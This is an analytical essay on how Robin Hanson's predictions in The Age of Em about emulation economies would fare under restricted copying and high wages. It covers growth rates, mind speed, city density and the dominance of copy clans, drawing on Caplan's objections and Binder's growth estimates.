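Hanson's predictions can be sorted into four groups by what would happen to them if copying were restricted and wages were high. Hanson does not sort them this way, so each prediction's group is inferred from the reasons he gives.

- *Survives*: the reasons for the prediction do not involve low wages, and it would hold about as strongly in the main test case.
- *Weakens*: some of the reasons still apply, but the effect would be smaller or less certain.
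- *Falls*: the reasons no longer apply. The opposite is not necessarily true, since well-paid emulations might behave that way for reasons of their own.
- *Depends on the rule*: the prediction would hold under some restrictions and not under others.

The last verdict is necessary because an equal allowance both raises wages and prevents the most productive people from supplying more labour than anyone else. If a prediction fails in the main test case, the cause may be the equal shares rather than the high pay. Sold permits help to separate these two causes, because they limit total labour but let employers choose whose copies do the work. However, permits leave most workers poor unless the emulations that run also own the permits. A fair comparison therefore sometimes needs a third arrangement, in which the government fixes the total running time, lets employers choose whom to copy, and ensures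 that the copies keep their pay.

A prediction can also fail indirectly, when another prediction it depends on fails. Hanson expects emulations to make goods very close to where they use them, because transport across a city would seem very slow to minds running at 1,000 times human speed. This reasoning doesn't depend on wages. But if a restriction led most emulations to run at human speed, a delivery across town would seem no slower to them than it does to people today, and this reason for local production would disappear.

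## Would the economy still double every month?

Hanson expects the emulation economy to double about once a month, mainly because factories could make new workers as fast as they make machines. An equal allowance would prevent that. Several of his other predictions assume a fast-growing economy, so they depend on how much growth would remain.

### Why Hanson expects monthly doubling

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that the pace of past growth depended on which inputs people could not easily increase. Farmers could have more children and make more tools, but good land was scarce, so each extra worker or tool added less output. Industrial societies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but skilled workers take decades to raise and train. Emulations would remove that shortage. If factories made both workers and machines, Hanson thinks the economy might double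 every month, every week or even faster, until raw materials and space on Earth ran short.

Hanson also estimates how quickly factories could copy themselves. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

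His remaining argument comes from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the fit he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and industry is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Another jump as large as the earlier ones would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that past jumps made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that another would mean doubling in a week to a month. Applied to today's doubling time of 15 years, though, those factors give about three weeks to three months. In the book, he settles on one month.

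The historical pattern is weak evidence because it rests on so few jumps. Another fit to the same data in the 1998 paper gives possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

Only the argument about the supply of workers directly requires unrestricted copying. The printer estimate concerns how fast machines can make machines, but machines need operators, and under an equal allowance there would soon be too few emulations to run them all. The historical argument does not depend on any particular cause, but if copying is restricted, something else would have to produce the next jump.

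### Fixed labour and producible labour

Barnett's production model shows why the supply of workers matters so much. Suppose labour is fixed and *b*, the exponent on machines and other capital, is 0.5. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 41 percent, and doubling output takes four times as many machines. Since output has to pay for the machines, the two end up growing at the same rate:

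long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ (1 − *b*)

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and doubles about every 35 years. Saving more would make the economy larger but would not change its long-run growth rate.

Now suppose that factories can also make workers, and that doubling the workers and machines together doubles output. Let *q* be the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and emulation hardware, and let *r* be the share of output that people reinvest. Leaving out wear and tear:

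growth = *r* × *q*

If workers and machines produce output equal to their own value every year, and people reinvest half of it, the economy doubles in about 17 months without any new inventions. If people reinvest all of it, the economy doubles in about eight months. For the economy to double every month with half of output reinvested, workers and machines would have to produce their own value every 22 days.

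Some things, such as land, would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, apply the first formula to this case, but let *b* cover everything that people can produce more of. Today that is capital, which receives about 33 percent of income, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines could replace all labour and land received 5 percent of income, *b* would be 0.95 and the same improvement would give growth of 20 percent.

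### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has a fuller model, in which output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, such as emulations. People can consume output or use it to make more capital, and computers keep getting cheaper.

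To simplify his model, Hanson assumes that human population, general technology and computer prices change at steady rates set outside it. He also assumes that capital never wears out and that new capital is ready for use at once. Increasing all the inputs together brings diminishing returns, which makes the growth estimates more cautious.

At first, machine workers cost too much, so humans do all the work, and wages rise with output per person, as they do today. Once computers are cheap enough that a machine worker is as good an investment as an ordinary computer, investors start buying both. They keep adding machine workers as long as those earn more than ordinary computers, so from then on the wage falls with the price of computers. Humans can still grow richer if they keep a constant share of the capital.

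The growth rates before and after this change are:

before = (*g* + *a* × *n* + *m* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *b* − *m*)

after = (*g* + (*a* + *m*) × *d*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b* − *m*)

Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year (*g*), that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year (*n*), and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes their rate of decline (*d*) about 35 percent a year. The exponents *a*, *b* and *m* measure how strongly output responds to labour, other capital and ordinary computers. He sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02.

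On these figures, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change and 45 percent after it, so the doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator of the fraction grows about fivefold because cheaper computers now mean cheaper workers. The denominator falls by about half because investors can now add labour as well as capital. Both effects require the number of workers to grow freely, and here it grows by about 80 percent a year.

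Hanson chose cautious numbers. If he raises the three exponents by a fifth, and lowers the growth of general technology to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time after the change falls below six months. The model alone still does not produce monthly doubling, so Hanson also relies on estimates of how fast factories could copy themselves and on the historical pattern.

### Caplan's objection

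In his review, Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He gives it a near-zero probability before looking at any arguments, because almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false. Hanson's arguments, in his view, are far too weak to raise that probability. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might slow construction, natural resources and good locations could run short, and slower humans would have to do any essential task that emulations did badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

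Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. The book is mainly about what happens once such obstacles are gone. The first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world.

In another reply to Hanson, Caplan said that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that emulations would cause it, and predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

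Recent calculations support part of each position. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US data on what 398 industries buy from one another and what equipment they need to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce its own factories, mines and power stations if machines did all the work. With today's production methods and all output reinvested, the economy would double in about a year. The estimate is 9 to 14 months after allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy, if factories run nearly or entirely around the clock. If people also consumed a substantial share of output, the doubling time would be roughly one to two years.

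In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigns production for a world of very cheap labour, using only methods that already exist or that industry used in the past. The economy then doubles every four to eight months, again with everything reinvested. An engineer who commented on that part had estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for an economy in which everything was a fifth of its normal size, because most industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale. The engineer called his or her own analysis much cruder than Binder's.

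Caplan therefore seems too confident that growth could not even double, provided emulations or other machines can do all the work. But he has good reason to doubt the one-month figure, which would need much better manufacturing than Binder considers. Binder's faster estimates also assume that regulation causes no delay, and such delay is one of Caplan's main reasons for doubt.

### Growth under an equal allowance

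The "before" formula covers a limit on copying, although Hanson does not apply the model to one. Suppose everybody already uses their full allowance and the number of original people stays constant. Labour then stops growing, so *n* is zero and the economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, doubling about every 20 years. Monthly doubling therefore does not happen in the main test case, and neither does the 18-month doubling of Hanson's cautious model.

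Growth could still be very fast while the first emulations were starting work. If they increased total labour tenfold, output in Hanson's model would eventually be about 3.3 times as high as it would have been without them. That is less than two extra doublings, after which growth would return to its slower rate.

This conclusion assumes the government fixes the allowance as a number of subjective years. Wages would then rise by 3.5 percent a year while hardware kept getting cheaper, so a wage multiple of ten would reach 100 in about six years. If the government instead kept raising the allowance to hold the wage multiple at ten, hours worked would grow as fast as under free copying. The table applies Hanson's figures to these rules and to a tax on running time, assuming hardware cost falls at the same rate as computer prices.

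| Rule | Long-run growth per year | Doubling time | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 45% | 18 months | Falls with hardware cost |
| Allowance fixed in subjective years | 3.5% | 20 years | Rises with output |
| Tax fixed in dollars per subjective hour | 7% | 9 years | Settles near the tax |
| Allowance enlarged to keep wages at ten times hardware cost | 45% | 18 months | Falls with hardware cost |

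Under the last rule, an hour's pay would buy less and less land but always ten hours of existence. The economy could therefore grow fast even with wages at a high multiple of subsistence. Fast growth requires a labour supply that can keep growing, whatever each hour earns.

Selling permits for a fixed amount of running time would slow growth as much as a fixed allowance. A limit on the number of emulations would slow it that much only once they could not be sped up any further. If emulations started at human speed and eventually ran a million times faster, labour could keep growing at the free-copying rate for about 17 years.

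These differences would also make it harder for one country to keep a restriction that others lack. If two countries start with economies of equal size and only one restricts copying with a fixed allowance, then on Hanson's figures the other country's economy would be more than 60 times the size of the restricted one after ten years.

### What else could speed up growth?

Better workers would raise growth only temporarily unless they kept improving. Under an equal allowance, each person could train one emulation and then use copies of it, so most working hours would come from well-trained minds in their prime. If that doubled the output of an hour's labour, the economy would eventually be about 43 percent larger than otherwise. If permits were sold, employers could also choose the ablest people, whom Hanson estimates to be four to five times as productive as the median person. That would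 be a one-time gain that a little more than doubled output.

More emulated researchers might also speed up invention. In one version of Hanson's model, technology improves with production experience. Steady growth in that version requires labour to grow, so a fixed allowance would eventually slow the economy further. But a little automation can greatly speed up growth. If machines take over enough work to lower the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating. This version is too sensitive to predict exact growth rates reliably, and Hanson does not rely on it for his main results.

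Even if copying emulations were strictly limited, other machines could bring back fast growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a path in which artificial intelligence first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses very small machines. The amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Since artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than Hanson assumed, it now seems a more likely source of such growth than brain emulation.

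However, if artificial intelligence could do every job as well and as cheaply as an emulation, employers would use it instead, and limits on copying would no longer keep emulated workers' wages high. Wages and growth could both be high if some valuable jobs still required a human mind. Hanson considers a case in which humans keep certain jobs, perhaps because customers value being served by a real person, and the exponent for their labour falls to 0.05 instead of zero. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it. Emulations with a fixed allowance would benefit in the same way if they held jobs like these. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that wages can rise rapidly when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people.

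### A longer and less hurried era

Hanson expects the era of emulations to last a year or two, which is 12 to 24 doublings at one per month. The same number of doublings would take 240 to 480 years at 20 years each, or 27 to 54 years at 27 months each. This assumes that an era ends after a certain amount of growth. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. A new technology could end the emulation era sooner, but a person alive at its start might well spend the rest of their life in it.

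That person's savings would also grow much more slowly. Hanson expects interest rates to be about as high as the growth rate, so in a year $10,000 would become about $41 million if the economy doubled every month, but only about $10,360 if it grew 3.5 percent a year. Retired humans with small savings could no longer count on the emulation economy to make them rich within months.

Durable buildings and machines would be worth more if the economy grew more slowly. If investments double in value every month, the first three months of rent make up seven-eighths of the present value of a building with a steady rent. At an interest rate of 3.5 percent, a building that lasts 30 years gets more than half of its value from rent after the tenth year. Binder makes a similar point about machines. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billion-fold during a machine's 30-year life, so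 the machine soon makes up a negligible part of the capital stock. Builders would then do better to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If growth were close to today's, they would have as much reason to build durable things as they do now.

If growth were slower, investors could also wait longer for large projects. Tesla built its Shanghai factory, Binder's example of fast construction, in 168 days. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in that time, so very few projects would be worth the wait. One that doubled every 20 years would grow by less than 2 percent. Planners could then spend months comparing designs without losing much, so thinking faster would also be less urgent.

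## Would minds still run fast and crowd into dense cities?

In Hanson's scenario, a typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed and lives in a hot, tightly packed city. Neither prediction is directly about wages, but both depend partly on how fast the economy grows. A speed of 1,000 suits an economy that doubles every month, and much of the crowding follows from that speed. If restrictions on copying slowed growth, emulations might think more slowly and live farther apart, whatever they earned.

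### What speed costs

Brain cells all act at once, so engineers can speed up an emulation by dividing its work among more processors. The cost of running it therefore rises in proportion to its speed, up to a limit. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, calls this limit the "top cheap" speed and estimates it in two ways.

One estimate of how fast emulations could run compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light. If signal delays set the limit, an emulated brain the size of a human one could run between one million and 300 million times faster. Another estimate compares reaction times. A neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program took 10,000 switching cycles to compute whether one neuron fires, the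 emulation would run a million times faster than a human. Expensive energy or cooling would lower the highest speed at which emulations are still cheap to run.

Above that speed, each further 1 percent increase in speed adds more than 1 percent to the cost. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that the maximum is about a billion times human speed. At the slow end, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to store its mind. Once memory is the main cost, slowing down further saves little.

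None of this depends on what emulations earn. Speed as an option therefore survives, unless the government limits speed itself.

Because cost rises in proportion to speed, running a mind faster also doesn't make its work cheaper. Some of Hanson's critics imagined a million top researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, finishing centuries of work in a fraction of a second. Hanson replied in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that they would cost at least as much as a trillion researchers at human speed. Running one mind faster is therefore worthwhile only if it helps to have that mind do more of the work or finish sooner.

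### What makes speed worth having

A single fast mind has an advantage in management. Suppose a firm has 341 employees in five levels, with four subordinates under each boss. The top three levels contain 21 people, who spend most of their time in meetings. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested replacing all 21 with one emulation running 21 times faster. It would not need meetings with itself, and its subordinates could speed up briefly whenever they met it. *Fast Em Bosses* extends the idea to the top thousand or more management jobs in a big organisation, and to large programs that one very fast emulation could write alone. But one mind is less well suited to some of the tasks and loses time switching between them. Hanson expects slower emulations to do fewer tasks but do them better.

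Higher wages hardly affect the choice between 21 managers at human speed and one at 21 times human speed. Both options use the same number of subjective hours, so one costs as much as the other whether an hour costs $1.10 or $10. An equal allowance of subjective time for each mind does affect the choice, because no mind could run at 21 times human speed all year unless the allowance were at least 21 subjective years.

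Speed also helps with deadlines. The book's *Introduction* predicts that emulations will finish large projects on time more often, though not always within budget, because managers can speed up whoever is behind. A short sprint might cost little if the hardware can absorb some extra heat. According to *Fast Em Bosses*, employers will be most tempted to speed up a project when it would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time, or when they are racing a competitor. Slow growth makes most projects less urgent, but a firm racing to patent an invention still has to beat its rival.

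Emulations could also take their time off at high speed. In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagined a worker who takes a day off and is back at work two minutes later, which requires about 720 times human speed. This would suit well-paid emulations, who could take more holidays without keeping clients waiting, though a day off would still use 24 hours of an allowance at any speed.

Some people expect vanity to push speeds much higher. Hanson's blog post *Henson On Ems* quotes Keith Henson, who thought emulated people might run a million times faster than humans because intelligence is sexually attractive. Hanson rejects the idea that this would push speeds to the physical limit, but he expects fast emulations to have high status because they would tend to be rich, hold the top jobs and win arguments. An equal allowance of running time would limit how far the rich could display their wealth through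 speed, whereas they could buy more time if the government sold permits.

There are other reasons to run minds more slowly. Emulations who often talk to each other want to run at similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to clump around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. Those who deal with humans would stay near human speed. They are a small minority in the book's scenario, but if a restriction left only about as many emulations as humans, many colleagues and customers would still be human. Speed is also inconvenient for anyone with a physical body, because the body that feels natural shrinks as speed rises, from about 30 centimetres tall at five or six times human speed to about two millimetres at 1,000 times.

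### A century-long career

These advantages do not explain why the typical speed should be about 1,000 times human speed, and not 10 or 100,000. *Variations* gives the book's estimate as 250 to 4,000 times human speed. Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the typical speed fits a career of about a century into the time the economy takes to double.

Hanson points out in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that early training stays relevant throughout a career that ends within about one doubling. The estimated speed of about 1,000 times human speed avoids two problems. Much slower emulations would see their jobs change before they retired, and much faster ones would notice delays when they talked to colleagues across the city.

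A century at 1,000 times human speed takes about 37 days, during which an economy that doubles monthly doubles 1.2 times. To give a worker the same number of doublings in an economy that grows at another rate, the speed has to be:

speed = career length ÷ (1.2 × doubling time)

If the economy doubles every 15 years, as it does today, 1.2 doublings take 18 years, and a mind would have to run at about 5.6 times human speed to fit a century-long career into that time. With the 20-year doubling time that Hanson's growth model gives for a fixed allowance, it would have to run at about 4.2 times human speed.

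Doublings are only a rough measure of how much jobs change. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson considers the possibility that half the growth of an emulation economy comes from making more emulations, so 1.2 doublings would contain only 0.6 doublings' worth of innovation. If all growth under a restriction came from innovation, a worker would have to finish within 0.6 doublings to see as little change. At today's growth rate, 0.6 doublings take nine years, so the worker would need a speed of about 11. Hanson does not make this adjustment, and even with it, that speed is far below the bottom of his range.

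The estimate could also be wrong even if copying were free and wages were at subsistence. Caplan doubts that emulations would even double today's growth rate. If he is right, the economy would take at least seven and a half years to double, and the matching speed would again be about 11 at most.

### Speed or more copies?

If the number of emulations were limited, each could earn more by running faster. Emulations might then speed up to well over 1,000 times human speed, until delays and losses from switching between tasks cancelled out the extra earnings.

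Under an equal allowance, every hour that one copy uses is an hour that another cannot use. If a person's copies all run at the same speed:

allowance = number of copies × speed × share of the year they run

In the earlier example, wages of $10 an hour allowed as much labour as 10 billion emulations at human speed. Shared equally among 8 billion people, that labour gives each person an allowance of 1.25 subjective years per calendar year. With that allowance, one emulation could run all year at 1.25 times human speed, or two could run all year, each at less than human speed. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed would use up the year's allowance in about 11 hours.

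Such bursts would help the emulation meet a deadline, but it would still have to retrain during its career, as people do now. It would need 80 calendar years to experience a century, however it divided up each year, and the economy would double four times in that period. Retraining would also be relatively expensive, because a person with a single emulation could not spread the cost over many copies.

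If employers wanted much more emulated labour, the allowance could be larger at the same wage. Someone with ten subjective years a year could run ten emulations at human speed, and each would see the economy double five times in a subjective century. The same person could instead run two at five times human speed, and each would see it double once. The career argument then supports running fewer, faster copies, but only up to about five times human speed.

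Selling permits would let people buy enough running time for any speed. But it would slow growth as much as a fixed allowance does, so most workers would still have little reason to run faster than about five times human speed, though some bosses might run much faster. If the government instead kept enlarging the allowance to hold wages at ten times hardware cost, growth would remain fast. On the figures in Hanson's growth model, the economy would double every 18 months. The speed matching that growth rate would be about 56 times human speed, and the allowance would be large enough for it after about five years.

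The prediction of a typical speed of 1,000 therefore depends on the rule. It fails in the main test case because growth is slow and each person's running time is limited, not because pay is high.

### How far apart can emulations meet?

People take at least a tenth of a second to react, so they do not notice a shorter delay in a virtual meeting. At 1,000 times human speed, that becomes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and a signal has to go there and back, so the other person can be at most 15 kilometres away. In general:

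greatest distance = reaction time × speed of light ÷ (2 × speed of the mind)

This distance is 15,000 kilometres divided by the mind's speed as a multiple of human speed. The figures in Hanson's 2012 talk fit this formula: about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times, and one metre at 16 million times. If signals travelled at half the speed of light, as they do in circuit boards, the distances would halve.

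The table combines this limit with the career calculation.

| Growth of the economy | Doubling time | Speed at which a 100-year career sees 1.2 doublings | Greatest distance for a meeting without noticeable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book's estimate for free copying | 1 month | 1,000 | 15 km |
| Hanson's cautious model of free copying | 18 months | 56 | 270 km |
| Twice today's growth rate | 7.5 years | 11 | 1,350 km |
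| Today's growth rate | 15 years | 5.6 | 2,700 km |
| Hanson's model with a fixed allowance | 20 years | 4.2 | 3,600 km |

At 5.6 times human speed, an emulation in London could meet one in Moscow without either noticing a delay. Delays over longer distances would only be a nuisance. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel like three-quarters of a second at this speed. At 1,000 times human speed, the same delay would feel like more than two minutes, too long for a conversation.

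A fast emulation could send its mind to hardware in another city and meet people there. But somebody might steal a copy on the way, and a stolen copy is worth more when wages are high. Well-paid emulations would have more reason to stay where they are and call.

### Why cities might grow

*Brain emulation economies* cites estimates that when a city doubles in size, each person produces 10 percent more and needs 11 percent less road and 9 percent less electrical cable. But doubling a city's size also brings 12 percent more crime and 34 percent higher congestion costs per person.

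City sizes depend on the balance between these gains and losses. In the farming era, crime, disease and the difficulty of transport kept most people in the smallest settlements. In rich countries today, about as many people live in cities of any given size as in cities twice as large. Hanson expects emulations to gather in a few enormous cities, perhaps only one. They could meet in virtual reality without adding to traffic, and well-designed computers could protect them from theft and disease.

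The gains may be smaller than these estimates suggest. In a standard model by Bettencourt, output per person rises with the one-sixth power of a city's population, or about 12 percent for each doubling. Goff (2026), in *Interaction Across Cities*, reports that most studies find a weaker effect, and some find no clear effect. The difference compounds with city size. Workers in a city 1,000 times as large as another would be 2.6 times as productive if each doubling added 10 percent, but 1.6 times as productive if it added 5 percent.

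Low wages would force emulations to take productivity gains like those from living in larger cities. Suppose an emulation earns $1.10 an hour and pays $1 an hour for hardware. If it moved to a city half as large and became about 9% less productive, its wage would fall to $1, and it would have to work every hour to pay for its hardware. An emulation earning $10 an hour would still earn about $9.09 after the same move, so it could afford to live in the smaller city if it had a reason to.

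Larger gains from clustering also don't always produce larger cities. Thisse, Turner and Ushchev (2021) found that when people in a standard urban model have different preferences, stronger economies of scale don't necessarily concentrate activity, and cheaper commuting doesn't necessarily disperse it. Well-paid emulations could afford to follow their preferences, but they would have fewer preferences about physical location. An emulation that likes the sea could have a virtual view of a beach while its hardware sits in the middle of a city.

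### Why live close together in virtual reality?

Caplan doubts that virtual beings would need cities. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he writes that it is unclear what would count as urban concentration for them. Telecommuting has not done much so far to make cities larger, and he thinks someone who lives in virtual reality loses most of the social reasons for living near other people.

Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual reality makes telecommuting a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, at least over short distances. Fast emulations can notice delays even within a city. Perhaps 20 percent of emulations would do physical tasks, and all of them would run on hardware that needs physical support.

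Experience with the internet gives Hanson some support. Goff (2026), in *Urban Scaling*, finds little evidence for the "death of distance", the idea that telecommunications make location unimportant. Goff also cites a study by Tranos and Ioannides in which countries with more internet use had more concentrated city populations. But people who meet online often also want to meet in person, which is easier in a city. Emulations would lose that reason to live in one if virtual meetings became nearly perfect.

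Caplan objects that virtual meetings, which could let a city grow without traffic jams, could also let people leave it and keep the same colleagues. In Hanson's scenario, signal delays stop them from leaving. This is a good answer if emulations run at 1,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, as in the main test case, emulations scattered across a continent could work together as if they shared an office, so Caplan's objection is much stronger.

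Emulations would therefore have less reason to cluster. Those who do physical work would still need to be near it, and it would probably still be cheaper to power, cool, repair and guard computers in large groups. But those groups could be hundreds of kilometres apart rather than concentrated in a few giant cities.

### How dense would the cities be?

Hanson's cities are extremely dense as well as large. Everyone wants to be near the centre, where the fastest emulations meet, so space there is expensive. *Infrastructure*, another chapter of the book, predicts that high rents will lead owners in city centres to build higher and deeper underground, and to pay extra for more compact computers. Large sections might sit under domes that keep out dust and damp, at temperatures and pressures that could kill a human.

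All this hardware produces heat, which is harder to remove from a larger city. If a city becomes twice as wide, deep and tall, it has eight times as much volume to cool but only four times as much surface through which to bring in cold air or water. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, argues that branching pipes solve this problem. Each time the city's volume doubles, it needs only one more size of pipe, which takes up the same additional fraction of the space. The economic advantages of a larger city eventually grow faster than the fraction of space the pipes take up.

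The prediction that pipes will fill about half of the city comes from a calculation about efficient circuits. Hanson expects future computers to waste less energy when their circuits run more slowly, although slower circuits mean buying more of them. If *v* is the speed of the circuits, *p* the price of a processor and *q* the price of energy and cooling:

cost of a unit of computing = *p* ÷ *v* + *q* × *v*

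Owners minimise total cost by spending as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Hanson concludes that cooling pipes would take up roughly half of the volume. This applies at any wage, and could be true of a single large computing centre as well as a city. Cooling makes extreme density possible, but people would need some other reason to want it.

Emulations in Hanson's scenario also crowd together because deliveries seem slow to fast minds. A half-hour delivery seems to take three weeks at 1,000 times human speed, but less than three hours at 5.6 times.

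In the main test case, emulations would not crowd into extremely dense cities. With wages at ten times hardware cost, the earlier example has only a hundredth of the running time that free copying would produce, so it needs about a hundredth of the hardware. That hardware could also be spread over a circle 2,700 kilometres across instead of 15, which has more than 30,000 times the area. Few emulations would pay high rents for the centre when they could meet the same people from a cheap site in a neighbouring country.

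A limit on the number of emulations, intended to keep wages high, could produce denser cities than free copying would. If the limit led emulations to run at 100,000 times human speed, they would have to be within 150 metres of one another to meet without delay.

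## Would a few copy clans still dominate?

An equal allowance would let each person run only a few copies at a time. Hanson instead expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the world's wages. In a population of a trillion, the leading clans would each have hundreds of millions of members.

That prediction combines several claims: clans exist, they are huge, about 1,000 of them earn most of the wages, their members trust one another, and they act as units of finance, law and politics. Clans would exist under any rule that allows a person a second copy. The other claims depend on how a restriction divides running time between people.

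### Why the best workers get nearly all the jobs

Today, the best tax accountant in the world can serve only a few clients. Everyone else has to hire somebody worse, so people of very different ability all find work. If that accountant is an emulation and anyone may pay for another copy, every client can hire the best. Other accountants could charge only slightly less, because a mind costs the same to run however good it is at accounting. Hanson therefore expects typical emulations to be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists are today.

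Copying also removes most differences in pay, since able workers are no longer scarce. Ability would then determine who works, but would hardly affect what they earn. As Hanson puts it, "ems who are paid at all are paid about the same".

One clan would not take every job, because nobody is best at everything and because clients benefit when suppliers compete. In a comment below Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism*, someone who appears to be Hanson says that most other products today have only a few suppliers, and argues that a thousand originals, trained and adjusted in different ways, would be plenty. Another commenter worried that about 100 originals, a figure from a podcast, would be too narrow a base for a whole economy. According to *Variations*, the leading clans' share of jobs and capital would slowly grow, partly because employers would learn which clans were best at which jobs.

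Hanson's reasons for concentration do not include low wages. Unlimited copying causes both.

### A worker who is 20 percent better

Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and only two people, Ana and Ben, know how to complete a certain tax form. Ana completes 1.2 forms an hour and Ben completes one, and their work is equally good.

With free copying, Ben's copies must charge at least $1 per form to pay for their hardware, while Ana's need only 83 cents. If Ana's copies agree on a price, they can charge 99 cents and take every client. If they undercut one another, the price falls to 83 cents, and Ben still has no work.

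Now suppose an equal allowance limits the supply of labour so much that a form sells for $10. Ana's copies cannot meet all the demand, so clients hire Ben's as well. Both clans work the same number of hours, and Ana's earns 20 percent more.

If the government instead sells permits, and a form still sells for $10, Ana's copies can pay up to $11 for an hour of running time and Ben's can pay only $9, so Ana's clan outbids Ben's for every permit.

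| Rule | Ana's hourly wage | Ben's hourly wage | What Ana's copies keep per hour after hardware and permits | Ana's share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | $1.00 to $1.20 | No work | Up to $0.20 | 100% |
| Equal allowance | $12 | $10 | $11 | 55% |
| Sold permits | $12 | No work | Up to $2 | 100% |

A worker who is 20 percent better is worth an extra 20 cents an hour under free copying and $2 under permits, so employers lose more by choosing the wrong person when running time is expensive.

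This comparison does not show whether high pay or equal shares of running time prevents concentration, because Ana's copies keep little of their wage under permits. So suppose the government fixes the total running time, lets employers choose whom to copy, and requires them to pay every copy $10 an hour that it can keep. Employers would still choose Ana because she completes more forms for the same money. Her clan would then have all the jobs despite the high wages, so equal shares of running time are what prevent concentration.

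### Three restrictions, three outcomes

If all 8 billion people had themselves scanned under an equal allowance, there would be 8 billion clans with equal running time, and the prediction that 1,000 clans earn most of the wages would be wrong. Hanson estimates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median. If so, and if each step up in ability raises productivity by the same percentage, the top 40 percent of people, or more than 3 billion clans, would earn roughly half of all wages.

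Pay would again depend on skill. If the median worker earned $10 an hour, the best would earn $40 to $50. Lawyers would earn more than janitors because, as today, people who are good at law would have only so many hours to sell. The workforce would also be no more elite than the people who chose to be scanned.

Social life would change as well. In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagined an emulation meeting a colleague called George. The emulation has never met this copy of George, but knows his history, personality and tastes from many other copies. Hanson compared this to life among foragers, who all knew each other. Familiarity would also lead members of common clans to discriminate against rarer ones. With 8 billion clans, most people an emulation met would be strangers, as in any large city now.

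Selling permits would preserve most of the concentration. With permits for 10 billion emulations at human speed, 1,000 leading clans could have up to 10 million members each. But if the government gave the permits to ordinary people, some would prefer to run an emulation of themselves. If the best workers earn $10 an hour and a person of median ability earns $2.50, the median person would earn $1.50 an hour as an emulation after hardware costs, but could get about $9 by renting out the permit. People with other wealth might accept losing about $7.50 an hour to live as emulations, so the most productive clans would do most of the work without making up the whole population.

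If the number of emulations is limited, which clans dominate depends on how places are allocated. If the government auctions them, the most productive clans win, as they do with permits. If existing emulations keep their places, the earliest clans win, even if they are less productive. Hanson argued in 1994 that if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an emulation, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

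The government could also give each person one place that nobody else can use. Every clan would then have one member, but a minority could still earn most of the wages by running fast. A million people at a million times human speed would supply as much labour as a trillion at human speed. That million would be about one person in 8,000, far more than Hanson's 1,000 clans but still a small elite. Each would live through a century in less than an hour, so the rule would have to let fresh copies from the archive replace them.

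### Would copies trust one another?

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even identical twins. Whatever their wages, two copies share every memory up to the moment of copying, so each knows a great deal about how the other thinks.

Copies can still want different things. In a discussion of *Boost For Being Best* on the blog Overcoming Bias, a commenter asked why an emulation would refuse to work for less than its clan's agreed wage if refusing meant ceasing to exist. Hanson replied that contracts would bind it.

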